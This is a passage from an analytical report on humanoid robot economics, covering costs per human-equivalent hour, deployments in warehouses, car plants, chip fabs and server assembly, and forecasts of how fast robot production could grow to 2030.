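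Agility's investor slides list three robots at GXO. If three had been there throughout, at the 2026 lease price, moving each tote would have cost more than $4. A person who costs $30.50 an hour and moves 30 totes an hour would move each one for about $1. The comparison may overstate Digit's cost per tote, since the warehouse may not have had more totes to move, and neither company has said how many a robot moves in an hour. But GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and doesn't expect one for a couple of years. GXO has still ordered Digits for two more warehouses.

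There is equally little data on hours. Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites by May 2026. TMTPost guesses that each site had three to five robots for one or two years, which would mean each robot worked 720 to 2,400 hours a year. At the current lease price, each robot would cost between $45 and $149 an hour. Because this range depends on a guess about the number of robots, it shows only that actual hours may be far below the 6,200 a year in Agility's plan.

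*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, by the robotics company Figure, describes how its Figure 02 humanoid placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over an 11-month project, the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. BMW required three parts per 84-second cycle. Figure aimed to place all three correctly more than 99% of the time and to need no human intervention during a shift. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not share how well the robots met these goals.

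At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, so the robots averaged roughly 150 seconds per cycle over 1,250 hours. This is a little over half the required pace of one cycle every 84 seconds. The average may include early tests and time spent waiting for the production line, so the robots may well have kept to 84 seconds when they were busy, but an employer pays for the waiting time too. BMW has since started a project in which the newer Figure 03 will sort parts for the assembly line, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. Neither BMW nor Figure has published a price.

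The best evidence that robots can reach human speed comes from a China Post parcel centre in Shenzhen. There, robots made by the Chinese company Robotera pick parcels out of a pile and place them on a conveyor. They handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests in Beijing, but only about 100 when they arrived in Shenzhen. The centre was dimly lit at night and full of reflections, and the parcels were softer and more irregular than in the tests. Engineers worked alongside the robots at night, fixing faults and retraining the AI. Huxiu reports that the rate reached 900 an hour in March 2026 and 1,200 by the end of May, about as fast as the most skilled workers there.

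In the formula, s rose from less than 0.1 to about 1 in roughly half a year. The engineers' time also cost money, but Robotera has not said how much, or how often people still have to step in. Each new site should be much cheaper if the robots can reuse what they learned in Shenzhen, but robot labour will stay expensive if the next parcel centre needs another six months of engineering.

Results from shorter trials are also promising. A humanoid moved 60 totes an hour during two weeks at a Siemens factory in Germany, according to Live in the Future. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. The Chinese company AgiBot's G2 robot was available for work 96% of the time over about 140 hours in a tablet factory. But 140 hours is less than a week of continuous operation,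 and a robot with a three-year life has to work for thousands of hours.

Nobody yet knows how long a humanoid lasts in regular use. Agility plans on five years, but its customers have had robots for less than three. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure 02. Figure retired the model soon after the project because Figure 03 was ready. Rapid progress can therefore make a robot obsolete before it wears out. If the $100,000 robot in the table lasted one year instead of three, its cost at human speed would rise from about $21 to $37 an hour.

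### What decides the date

The next table starts from the $100,000 robot at half speed and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $41 |
| Price falls to $20,000 | $15 |
| Robot reaches human speed | $21 |
| Robot works 6,000 hours a year | $30 |
| Robot lasts five years | $35 |
| One supervisor looks after 50 robots | $36 |
| AI computing becomes free | $39 |

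A fivefold fall in the robot's price has the largest effect, and would by itself bring the hourly cost below the minimum wage in California or Washington state. It would not bring the cost below the federal minimum, because even if the robot were free, electricity, AI and supervision would cost $4.03 an hour, or $8.06 for the same amount of work at half speed.

Getting below $7.25 an hour therefore also requires faster work or less supervision, and these will probably improve together. If better AI helps a robot drop fewer parts and recover from mistakes, the robot gets more done in an hour and needs help less often. The fall in price depends on the same progress, because Agility and its competitors need orders for thousands of robots to make the parts cheap, and customers like GXO won't buy that many until the robots earn them a return.

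Benjie Holson, a robotics director at Robust.AI, reached a similar conclusion in *Humanoid Robots* around 2024. He imagined a $60,000 robot that lasted three years and cost $26,000 a year to own, repair and supervise. If it did as much work as the $30-an-hour worker it replaced on one shift, it would save $75,000 a year. Holson then assumed that the robot would take three times as long as a person and stand idle 15% of the time because it couldn't switch between tasks. This reduced the saving to $21,000 a year, less than the robot's $26,000 annual cost. Holson has a commercial interest, since his employer makes robots that are not humanoids, but he favored the humanoid by assuming a low price and only one remote supervisor for every 50 robots.

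The date therefore depends mainly on s, the amount of work a robot gets right in an hour compared with a person. Because s differs greatly between jobs, the cost will fall below the minimum wage sooner in some jobs than in others. Robots have already matched skilled workers at sorting parcels at one site, and the cost of that work could fall below the federal minimum wage in the early 2030s if robot prices drop to about $20,000. Holson found that robots took more than ten times as long as people on fiddly tasks such as putting a shirt on a hanger. At a tenth of human speed, even a $20,000 robot would cost $62 to do what a person does in an hour.

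## How much of chip and robot making do robots do today?

Machines do almost all the repetitive work inside a leading fab. People still build the fab, repair its equipment and assemble the servers that hold the finished chips. AI-controlled robots have begun to take over parts of this work, but as of late 2026 most of them are in trials or doing one narrow job, such as inspecting pumps.

| Step | Mostly machines | Mostly people |
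|---|---|---|
| Mining and materials | Driving trucks at some large mines, refining silicon | Placing explosives, repairs |
| Building fabs and data centres | Digging and lifting, usually with an operator | Fitting pipes, cables and equipment |
| Processing wafers | Moving wafers, printing and etching circuits | Investigating faults, adjusting the process |
| Maintaining equipment | Monitoring, some inspection | Cleaning, replacing parts, repairs |
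| Packaging chips | Cutting, mounting, wiring and testing chips | Tending machines, moving materials |
| Assembling AI servers | Placing components on circuit boards | Fitting trays and cables, fixing faults |
| Making robots | Cutting and shaping parts | Final assembly and wiring |

### From the mine to the finished fab

Mining companies began replacing drivers long before anyone sold a humanoid robot. Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks at iron-ore mines in Western Australia since 2008, and driverless trains carry the ore to the coast. Staff supervise both from Perth, well over 1,000 kilometres away, but repair crews still have to travel to the mine. The trucks work well partly because the company owns the roads and decides who may use them.

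Large equipment does most of the work of making silicon wafers. Chemical plants purify the silicon, furnaces grow it into crystals, and saws slice the crystals into wafers. People supervise and repair this equipment.

Construction is much further from automation. TSMC said in December 2022 that more than 10,000 construction workers had helped build its site in Arizona. A fab needs a clean room and a dense network of pipes for water, gases and chemicals, and the work changes from one part of the building to the next. Construction robots mostly do one task each. For example, Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings, and a machine from Dusty Robotics prints the floor plan on the concrete so that crews know where the walls go. Both save time, but neither can install pipes. Once the building is ready, engineers spend months installing and adjusting the largest chipmaking machines.

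### How wafers move through a fab

Fabs automated wafer handling around 2000, when chipmakers moved to 300-millimetre wafers. A full box of 25 weighs roughly nine kilograms, too much for people to lift all day, and people also shed particles that ruin chips. So engineers designed the new fabs around hoists that run on rails under the ceiling. A hoist lowers a sealed box onto a machine, and a small robot arm inside the machine takes out one wafer at a time. When the machine has finished, software chooses the next machine and sends a hoist to collect the box. A wafer for an advanced chip goes through many hundreds of steps over several months.

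A humanoid would add nothing here. The hoist can do only one job, but it works day and night and takes up no floor space.

Many older fabs use 200-millimetre wafers. The boxes that hold these wafers are light enough to carry, and people often still move them by hand or on carts. These fabs therefore have more simple manual work left for a mobile robot than modern fabs, where the main manual work is maintenance and repair.

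### Maintaining the machines

Chipmaking machines get dirty and wear down as they run. The plasma that etches patterns into a wafer also leaves deposits on the chamber walls and erodes the parts inside. Technicians regularly stop the machine, open it, clean it, replace worn parts, then seal and test it. When this work is scheduled before anything breaks, it is called preventive maintenance. A mistake can leave a leak or stray particles, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work).

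Samsung has formed a team to develop and deploy robots in its fabs, as Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. The robots will probably start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. This was only a plan in September 2026, but specialised maintenance robots already exist. In December 2024, Lam Research, which makes etching machines, introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a mobile base that works under a technician's guidance. It can tighten bolts to an exact setting and clean deposits out of a chamber.

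Samsung is also working with SK hynix and Micron, the other two big makers of memory chips, on a common charging standard that would let mobile robots from different manufacturers share chargers. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) links this to a wider push towards fabs without people. The three rivals probably expect to have many robots, since they would hardly bother to agree on a charger for a handful, but the standard is not evidence of what those robots will be able to do.

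GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has published better evidence from everyday use. Its four-legged Spot robots, made by Boston Dynamics, inspect equipment in the sub-fab, the level that houses pumps and other supporting machinery. Two Spots in Singapore walked nearly 900 kilometres and made more than 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026, with a 99% success rate, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). Each robot made roughly 200 inspections a day. GlobalFoundries has also used Spot in Burlington, Vermont, for more than four years, and will now send it to its fabs in New York state and Dresden.

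Inspecting a pump is much easier than repairing it. Spot looks for unusual heat and reports possible faults with suggested fixes (Subhani, 2026, *Singapore key to US chipmaker GlobalFoundries' quest to equip humanoid robots*), but a person has to do the repair. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) gives the 99% as the success rate for missions, but one mission could include many inspections, so it is unclear exactly what the figure refers to. The figure also doesn't show how many faults Spot missed.

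GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas, a humanoid also made by Boston Dynamics, in early 2027. The tests are meant to identify possible uses, work out how to fit the robot into a fab, and start training it for specific tasks. Nobody yet knows which fab jobs Atlas could do or how fast it could do them. Its other field tests are at a Hyundai car plant in Georgia. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018, so success in its fabs would not show that a robot could look after an EUV machine.

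### Humanoids in chip packaging

The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics had a humanoid called RoBee in its packaging and test plant in Malta by December 2025, according to the robot's maker, Oversonic Robotics (2025). That was before GlobalFoundries began testing humanoids, although The Korea Daily calls GlobalFoundries the first chipmaker to do so. Packaging means cutting a finished wafer into chips, then mounting and wiring each one so it can connect to a circuit board. Specialised machines do this precise work, so a humanoid is more likely to be useful for moving materials between them.

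STMicroelectronics expects to deploy more than 100 humanoid robots over the next few years, according to *Legacy European chip maker STMicro starts deploying humanoid robots to cut costs* (Griffin, 2026). They would do routine and physically demanding tasks, according to 3DTested's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*, which cites Reuters. A hundred humanoids would be one for every 500 of the company's employees, who number about 50,000.

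Fabio Gualandris, STMicroelectronics' head of manufacturing, told Il Sole 24 Ore that the company had looked for robots with industrial uses and avoided ones designed to impress or steered with a joystick. But Oversonic Robotics, which makes the robot, announced in *STMicroelectronics, Fondazione ENEA Tech Biomedical and SpotInvest acquire a stake* that STMicroelectronics is now a part owner as well as a customer. Oversonic describes the Malta robot as part of the plant's operations, but a single robot at one plant is closer to a trial.

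### What happened to the Houston humanoids?

A finished AI chip still has to be installed in a server. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a computer with 72 AI chips, and it is the size of a large cabinet. Machines make most of the components, but as of 2025 people had always done the final assembly of such systems, according to AleksandarK's *Humanoid Robots to Assemble NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72*.

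Nvidia and Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes more than 40% of the world's AI servers, planned to use humanoid robots at a new factory in Houston by the first quarter of 2026, according to Christa in *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA*. Tom's Hardware explained in *Nvidia products could be made using humanoid robots for the first time* that the site looked suitable because it was newer and had more space than Foxconn's existing factories.

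The target date has passed, and there is no public sign that humanoids routinely assemble servers in Houston. In October 2026, Foxconn still hoped to extend the idea to other sites in Texas, Wisconsin and California. NVIDIA describes wheeled humanoids in Foxconn's factories that pick and place parts, use two arms together and fasten screws. But Foxconn gave more attention to industrial and medical robots at its 2026 technology day, according to *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* (Liao, 2026).

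The two companies have published results for a different project, which uses specialised robots. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) covers the announcement (Hon Hai is Foxconn's formal name). The robots work on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its computers before delivery. They fit a metal bar that carries power, screw it in place at 16 points, and plug in four cables, a task with very little room for error. The Russian technology site ServerNews gives the results.

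| Task | Success rate | Target | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the power bar | Over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plug in four cables | 90–95% | Not given | About 160 seconds | 72 seconds |

The robots take about 320 seconds for work that Nvidia wants done in 196, so they run at roughly 60% of the target speed. The success rates are a bigger problem. If the 90–95% rate applies to each cable separately, all four go in correctly only 66–81% of the time. Including the power bar, about a quarter to a third or more of the trays would have at least one failed step. The robots might correct some failures by trying again, but a person would have to fix the rest. Nvidia says the system isn't ready for wide use, partly because the arms don't yet coordinate well when plugging in cables.

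AI is doing better at planning and inspection. Foxconn says factory AI has cut the labour needed for production scheduling by 25%, according to EconoTimes' *Foxconn Reports 2.48x Faster Training on DGX SuperPOD With DGX GB200 Systems*. NVIDIA (2026) says its software improved defect detection by 5–20% at Wistron's AI hardware factory in Fort Worth, Texas. The inspection company Instrumental sells a system that spots faults in server trays while they are still on the line, so operators can fix them immediately. These claims all come from companies with something to sell, but they fit what Spot does in Singapore, where software finds the problem and a person fixes it.

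Foxconn told investors in August 2026 that its shipments of AI server racks would more than double from the previous year. It expects people to still be assembling the racks, so a shortage of assembly workers does not seem to be limiting AI hardware production at the moment.

### Building data centres in factories

Nvidia and Foxconn are also trying to move some construction work indoors. From early 2027, Foxconn will make container-sized sections of data centres in Houston, according to Yicai's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026). Each section will leave the factory with its computers installed and tested, and a customer could then have it running in as little as 14 days.

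The 14 days start only when the site is ready, so they exclude the work of laying foundations and connecting to the power grid. But building in a factory could eventually make automation much easier, because a robot would repeat the same job in the same place, whereas a building site changes every day.

### Robots that build robots

Industrial robots have helped make other industrial robots for decades. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has run parts of its factories without lights or staff since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time. These factories come closer to the robot cycle than anything else in routine operation, but they still need people to do maintenance and other companies to supply chips and materials.

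Humanoid makers have only recently begun to build large factories. The Chinese company UBTECH opened one in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). It covers about 14,000 square metres and has a target capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, some with legs and some with wheels. A factory that makes humanoids does not necessarily use them in production.

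Several American companies have said that they want their humanoids to help build more humanoids:

- Agility announced in 2023 that Digit would move totes around its factory in Oregon.
- Figure announced in 2025 that its robots would work on its own production line.
- Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced in 2025 that they would test Apptronik's Apollo robot on jobs such as sorting parts and delivering them to the line. Apollo could later help to build more Apollos.

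Tesla likewise plans to use its Optimus humanoid in its own factories. These were all announcements, and there is far less evidence of routine use than for Fanuc. The early tasks are also mostly carrying and sorting. Threading cables through a robot's arm is more like plugging cables into a test tray, which Nvidia's robots still do too slowly and with too many errors.

### Specialised machines or humanoids?

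Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks it is a mistake to expect factories full of humanoids building humanoids. In *Toward deep automation*, on his AI Prospects newsletter, he argues that humanoids are needlessly expensive, clumsy and slow for mass production. A single robot hand cost €110,000 in 2022. Most of the movement in a modern factory already comes from simple machines that people wouldn't call robots.

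Drexler imagines a product that takes 1,000 separate motions to make. If a general-purpose robot makes one motion per second, 1,000 robots, each building whole products, would together finish one product per second. A factory could instead pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one of the motions. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain costs as much as ten robots and finishes ten products per second, so it produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

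The numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the cost of designing the chain and getting it to work. If that cost as much as another 990 robots, the chain would still make ten times as many products as 1,000 robots bought for the same money. But if customers wanted only one product per second, the advantage would disappear. Specialised machines therefore pay off only if the product's design stays the same for long enough, and sales are large enough, to cover the cost of the engineering.

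Nvidia's test trays meet neither condition. Nvidia makes relatively few of them and changes the design often, so it considers a fixed assembly line impractical and wants robots that can adapt. Drexler would answer that AI will make engineering cheaper. If AI can design a specialised machine and program the tools that make its parts, such machines will pay off for smaller production runs too. He cites a Chinese company that used AI to redesign a chess-playing robot's arm. The company says that the original arm would have pushed the price to about $40,000 and that AI helped bring the cost down to $1,000.

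Existing factories are a harder case for Drexler's argument, because engineers designed them for human workers. Drexler accepts this and describes humanoids as a retrofit for the jobs that people still do there. In Vermont, GlobalFoundries could have installed thousands of fixed sensors, but it chose to send a robot, Spot, around to take readings. According to a case study by Boston Dynamics, fitting sensors to every machine would have cost too much, and such long-lived equipment needed only periodic checks. Boston Dynamics sells Spot and so has an interest in promoting this example, but the reasoning is sound. It supports walking robots in general more than humanoids, since Spot has four legs and no hands in this job.

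Some observers expect humanoids to make automation easier for more companies by letting them automate a job without rebuilding the room, including Liu (2026) in *TM Technology pushes into physical intelligence with its first humanoid robot*. The Star reports in *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) that others doubt the savings will be as large as promised.

Drexler seems right about work that repeats millions of times, such as that done by the hoists in modern fabs. His case is weaker for repairs and construction. He considers the assembly of one-off machines less important because it is rare, but it would not be rare in an industrial explosion, since an industry that doubles every year has to build as much new plant in a year as it already owns. Drexler replies that such an industry could also mass-produce its production machines, with human help where necessary.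 People or robots would still have to install those machines and repair them when they broke in unexpected ways.

### Where the loop is still open

A small version of the loop already works in software. Foxconn builds AI servers, trains models on Nvidia systems and uses AI to plan its production. But people still carry out much of the plan, and the planning AI does not repair broken equipment such as etching machines.

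Robots could increase output even if they did only part of the work. If they did half of the human work in a fab, the same staff could run two fabs. At 90% the staff could run ten, and at 99% they could run 100, provided that people could move easily between sites. Each of these gains ends when the staff are fully occupied again. For production to keep growing without more people, robots would have to do the remaining work too, including repairing the fab's equipment and each other.

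A more meaningful milestone than any current deployment would be a robot that opened a chipmaking machine, replaced the worn parts and returned it to production at the same yield, week after week, with no technician present. Today's robots are a long way from that. Spot reports a hot pump to a technician, Dextro needs a technician to guide it, and Nvidia's robots still fail too often at plugging in cables.

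## How quickly could robot production grow?

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and will probably make 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026. If robots soon became good enough to do most manual work, factories run by people could plausibly make several million a year by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd estimates that production could reach a billion a year within about five years, but that looks much too fast, because the industries that make precision gears, screws and sensors would have to grow enormously too.

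These figures are for the period when people still build and staff the factories. A fully automated economy might grow faster, but it would need a large stock of capable robots first.

### Growth so far

Epoch AI estimated how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been growing since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
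| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

If humanoids kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million of them in 2031. Epoch AI puts little weight on this projection. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The quadruped trend is more reliable because customers use those robots for inspection and security. Chinese companies now sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, less than a tenth of what Boston Dynamics charges.

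Robot production can grow slowly even when robots are profitable. Robotic arms have done profitable factory work for decades, yet their production still takes eight years to double. But an arm suits only a limited range of jobs, and a robot that could do most manual work would have a far larger market.

Humanoid robot production has continued to grow quickly in 2026. Three research firms have published counts for the first half of the year. IDC's appears in IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), Counterpoint's in 凤凰网科技's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global's (SAG's) in TechNode (2026).

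| Research firm | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 5.3x | 5 months |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Almost 4x | 6 months |
| SAG | About 19,100 | 3.7x | 6 months |

The firms probably differ over what counts as a humanoid, but they agree that China dominates. SAG credits Chinese companies with more than 97% of shipments. The largest, AgiBot, shipped 8,400 robots by SAG's count and 9,700 by Counterpoint's. Unitree shipped 5,900 by one count and more than 7,000 by the other, and no other company shipped much more than 1,000.

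Many of these robots are too small for factory work. CGTN (2026) reports that only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size. Counterpoint reports that about 13% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses, a combined total of roughly 4,000 robots. More than 60% went into entertainment, research, education and collecting training data. SAG puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, which seems to contradict Counterpoint's figures unless "commercial" includes paid performances and greeting customers in shops.

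Demand from industry is growing, though. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, has raised its 2026 shipment target for industrial humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it would have to deliver about four times as many in the second half to meet the target. But Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says the use of humanoids is at an early, exploratory stage, mostly in pilot projects (Hu 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*).

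Forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (April 2026) predicted that companies would ship more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030. In September, IDC raised its forecast to more than 750,000. Even at the higher figure, shipments would take about a year to double, twice as long as they do now.

### What a sudden rise in demand could do

IDC's forecast does not assume a breakthrough. Epoch AI asks what would happen if a breakthrough suddenly made robots useful for a huge range of jobs. Manufacturers would have almost unlimited orders and money. Epoch AI looked for similar past surges and compared how fast production grew before and after each one. In the table, 2.8x means production was 2.8 times the previous year's.

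| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |

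Epoch AI treats 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and applies it to robots. It supposes that the surge comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and production is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5x a year. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5x to 5.5x a year. After three years, production would reach roughly 9 to 34 million a year, which Epoch AI rounds to 10–30 million.

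The top of that range is hard to believe. Growth of 5.5x a year would be faster than any case in the table, and humanoid makers would have to sustain it for three years. The wartime industries also had governments that could order car companies to stop making cars. But robots that could replace a large share of manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or artillery shells, so companies would have a stronger incentive to solve problems quickly.

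### Building and staffing the factories

Building new factories would take up much of the first year or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Epoch AI thinks 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more typical. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, and converting an existing car plant would be quicker. Ford, for example, took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles.

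The United States can't simply make up the difference with imports. In July 2026 it banned imports of new Chinese humanoid and quadruped models and some of their parts, according to 芯智讯's *中国厂商拿下全球97%人形机器人市场，智元超宇树居第一* (2026).

To estimate how much factory space the industry would need, Epoch AI starts from RoboFab, Agility's factory in Oregon, which has 70,000 square feet (about 6,500 square metres) and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumes the factory could make 6,000 a year, or about one per square metre, which is roughly the rate at which car factories make cars. UBTECH's new factory in Liuzhou would make slightly fewer robots per square metre, even if it reached its target. At RoboFab's assumed rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 10 square kilometres of factories, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

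Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 people could build those factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them looks too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and staffing 10 square kilometres of factory at the same density would take nearly 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but perhaps not six times fewer. Still, the world's carmakers employ several million people, so finding even 800,000 workers would probably not be the main obstacle.

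Completed factories can also stay mostly idle. RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, a small fraction of its target. The reason may be a lack of orders, but a company's announced capacity is still a poor guide to its production.

### The gears that would run out first

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that reduces speed and increases turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy arm or leg. Robots require precision reducers, with parts accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

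Epoch AI divided the world's yearly supply of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid.

| Reducer | Typical use | World supply per year | Number per humanoid | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other joints that carry weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 humanoids |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 humanoids |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million humanoids |

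A robot needs all three, so the scarcest types limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. The true limit today is lower, because this calculation assumes that humanoids get every reducer in the world, with none left for industrial arms and other machines.

Other parts would run short later. Existing supplies of torque sensors, which measure turning force, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. There are enough planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, for 1.5 million, and enough servo motors for 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that demand from robots would barely affect the market.

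Better hands would lower the limit on how many robots could be built. Epoch AI notes that if other companies copied the complicated hands of Tesla's Optimus, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. If the total rose from 22 to 66 and all the extra reducers were strain wave gears for the fingers, the world's 12 million strain wave gears would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. The problem may be avoidable, because warehouse and light factory work doesn't require a full human hand, and good software has allowed robots with simple grippers to do quite precise tasks.

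Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips and don't require a clean room. Chinese companies are already expanding quickly and accepting lower profits than the established Japanese suppliers. Epoch AI expects production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. If demand surged, it thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase would be plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

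### Epoch AI's scenario for 2030

Putting factories and parts together gives lower numbers than the wartime comparison. Epoch AI again assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027. Companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. By the end of 2030, they could be making humanoids at these yearly rates:

- **1.5 to 3 million** is clearly achievable.
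- **5 to 10 million** is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of new factories open on time.
- **More than 15 million** would require unusual luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

The scenario assumes that capable robots arrive on schedule and that money is no constraint. It also assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, with no help from superintelligent AI or the robots themselves. Either could speed up growth, but the robots couldn't contribute much until companies had built a lot of them.

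The lowest range, 1.5 to 3 million robots a year, requires slower growth than in early 2026. Starting from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, production would reach 1.5 million within three years if it doubled about every 12 months, and 3 million if it doubled about every nine. The surge matters to the scenario mainly as a source of demand, because research laboratories and dance shows won't buy millions of robots. Reaching 5 to 10 million would require production to double every six to eight months for three years, which is a much bolder assumption once the industry is large.

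Ten million robots a year would still be few compared with the number of people who do manual work. At that rate, making a billion would take a century.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Todd reaches a far higher number by assuming that car factories switch to robots, as American car companies switched to tanks and planes in the Second World War. He compares the two products by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. Todd assumes that only half the capacity would survive the conversion:

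90 million × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounds this to a billion and suggests the switch might take less than five years. He also asks people who know about manufacturing how feasible this is.

The calculation treats a kilogram of car as equal to a kilogram of robot. But much of a car's weight is in its body, wheels, seats and windows, and a press that stamps car doors can't make a precision gear. With Epoch AI's numbers, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times the current supply. Even a 30-fold increase would leave reducer makers far short. Car gearbox factories could perhaps help, and designers might find ways to use fewer reducers, but either change would have to be enormous. Todd acknowledges that some other input, such as a particular sensor, might become the bottleneck.

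An estimate based on floor space is also lower. If a factory can make about as many humanoids per square metre as cars, converting every car plant in the world would end car production and yield roughly 80 million robots a year. That is still a huge number, but only about a tenth of Todd's figure.

Todd expects a much slower expansion without car factories. If production doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in several of its early years, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, or 14 if it started from about 50,000 in 2026. Todd adds that superintelligent AI could speed up the expansion by 2 to 10 times, which Epoch AI doesn't consider. This explains part of the gap between their estimates, but the weight calculation doesn't depend on superintelligence, and it is too optimistic even as a rough guide.

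### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

Tesla is trying a small version of what Todd proposes. At its factory in Fremont, California, it removed the production lines for its Model S and Model X cars to make room for Optimus. Tesla reported in its update for the second quarter of 2026 that construction had begun and that production should start later in the year.

In its third-quarter report, published on 21 October, Tesla announced that it had started production on the new line and made its first production-quality robots. It also said that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product (Hu 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). The conversion therefore seems to have taken months, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 10 months for retooling an American car plant.

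Reaching high output will take longer. Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the "vast majority" of the line was in place but reaching full speed would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). In December, Musk said he expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

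Nobody outside Tesla knows how many Optimus robots the line makes now. Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for Optimus's output, orders or revenue, and left the entry for its production capacity blank (Yi, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

If the line reaches its design capacity, Todd's comparison by weight will look more accurate than the comparison by floor space. Tesla used to list the capacity of its Model S and X lines as 100,000 cars a year, so it hopes to make about ten robots for each car those lines could have made. Todd's calculation implies about nine, while the comparison by floor space implies about one.

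The supply of parts is a bigger problem for Todd's estimate. Musk said on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call that Optimus would be the hardest product the company had ever tried to mass-produce, because every part was new. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk said, so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the one in shortest supply limits how many robots Tesla can finish.

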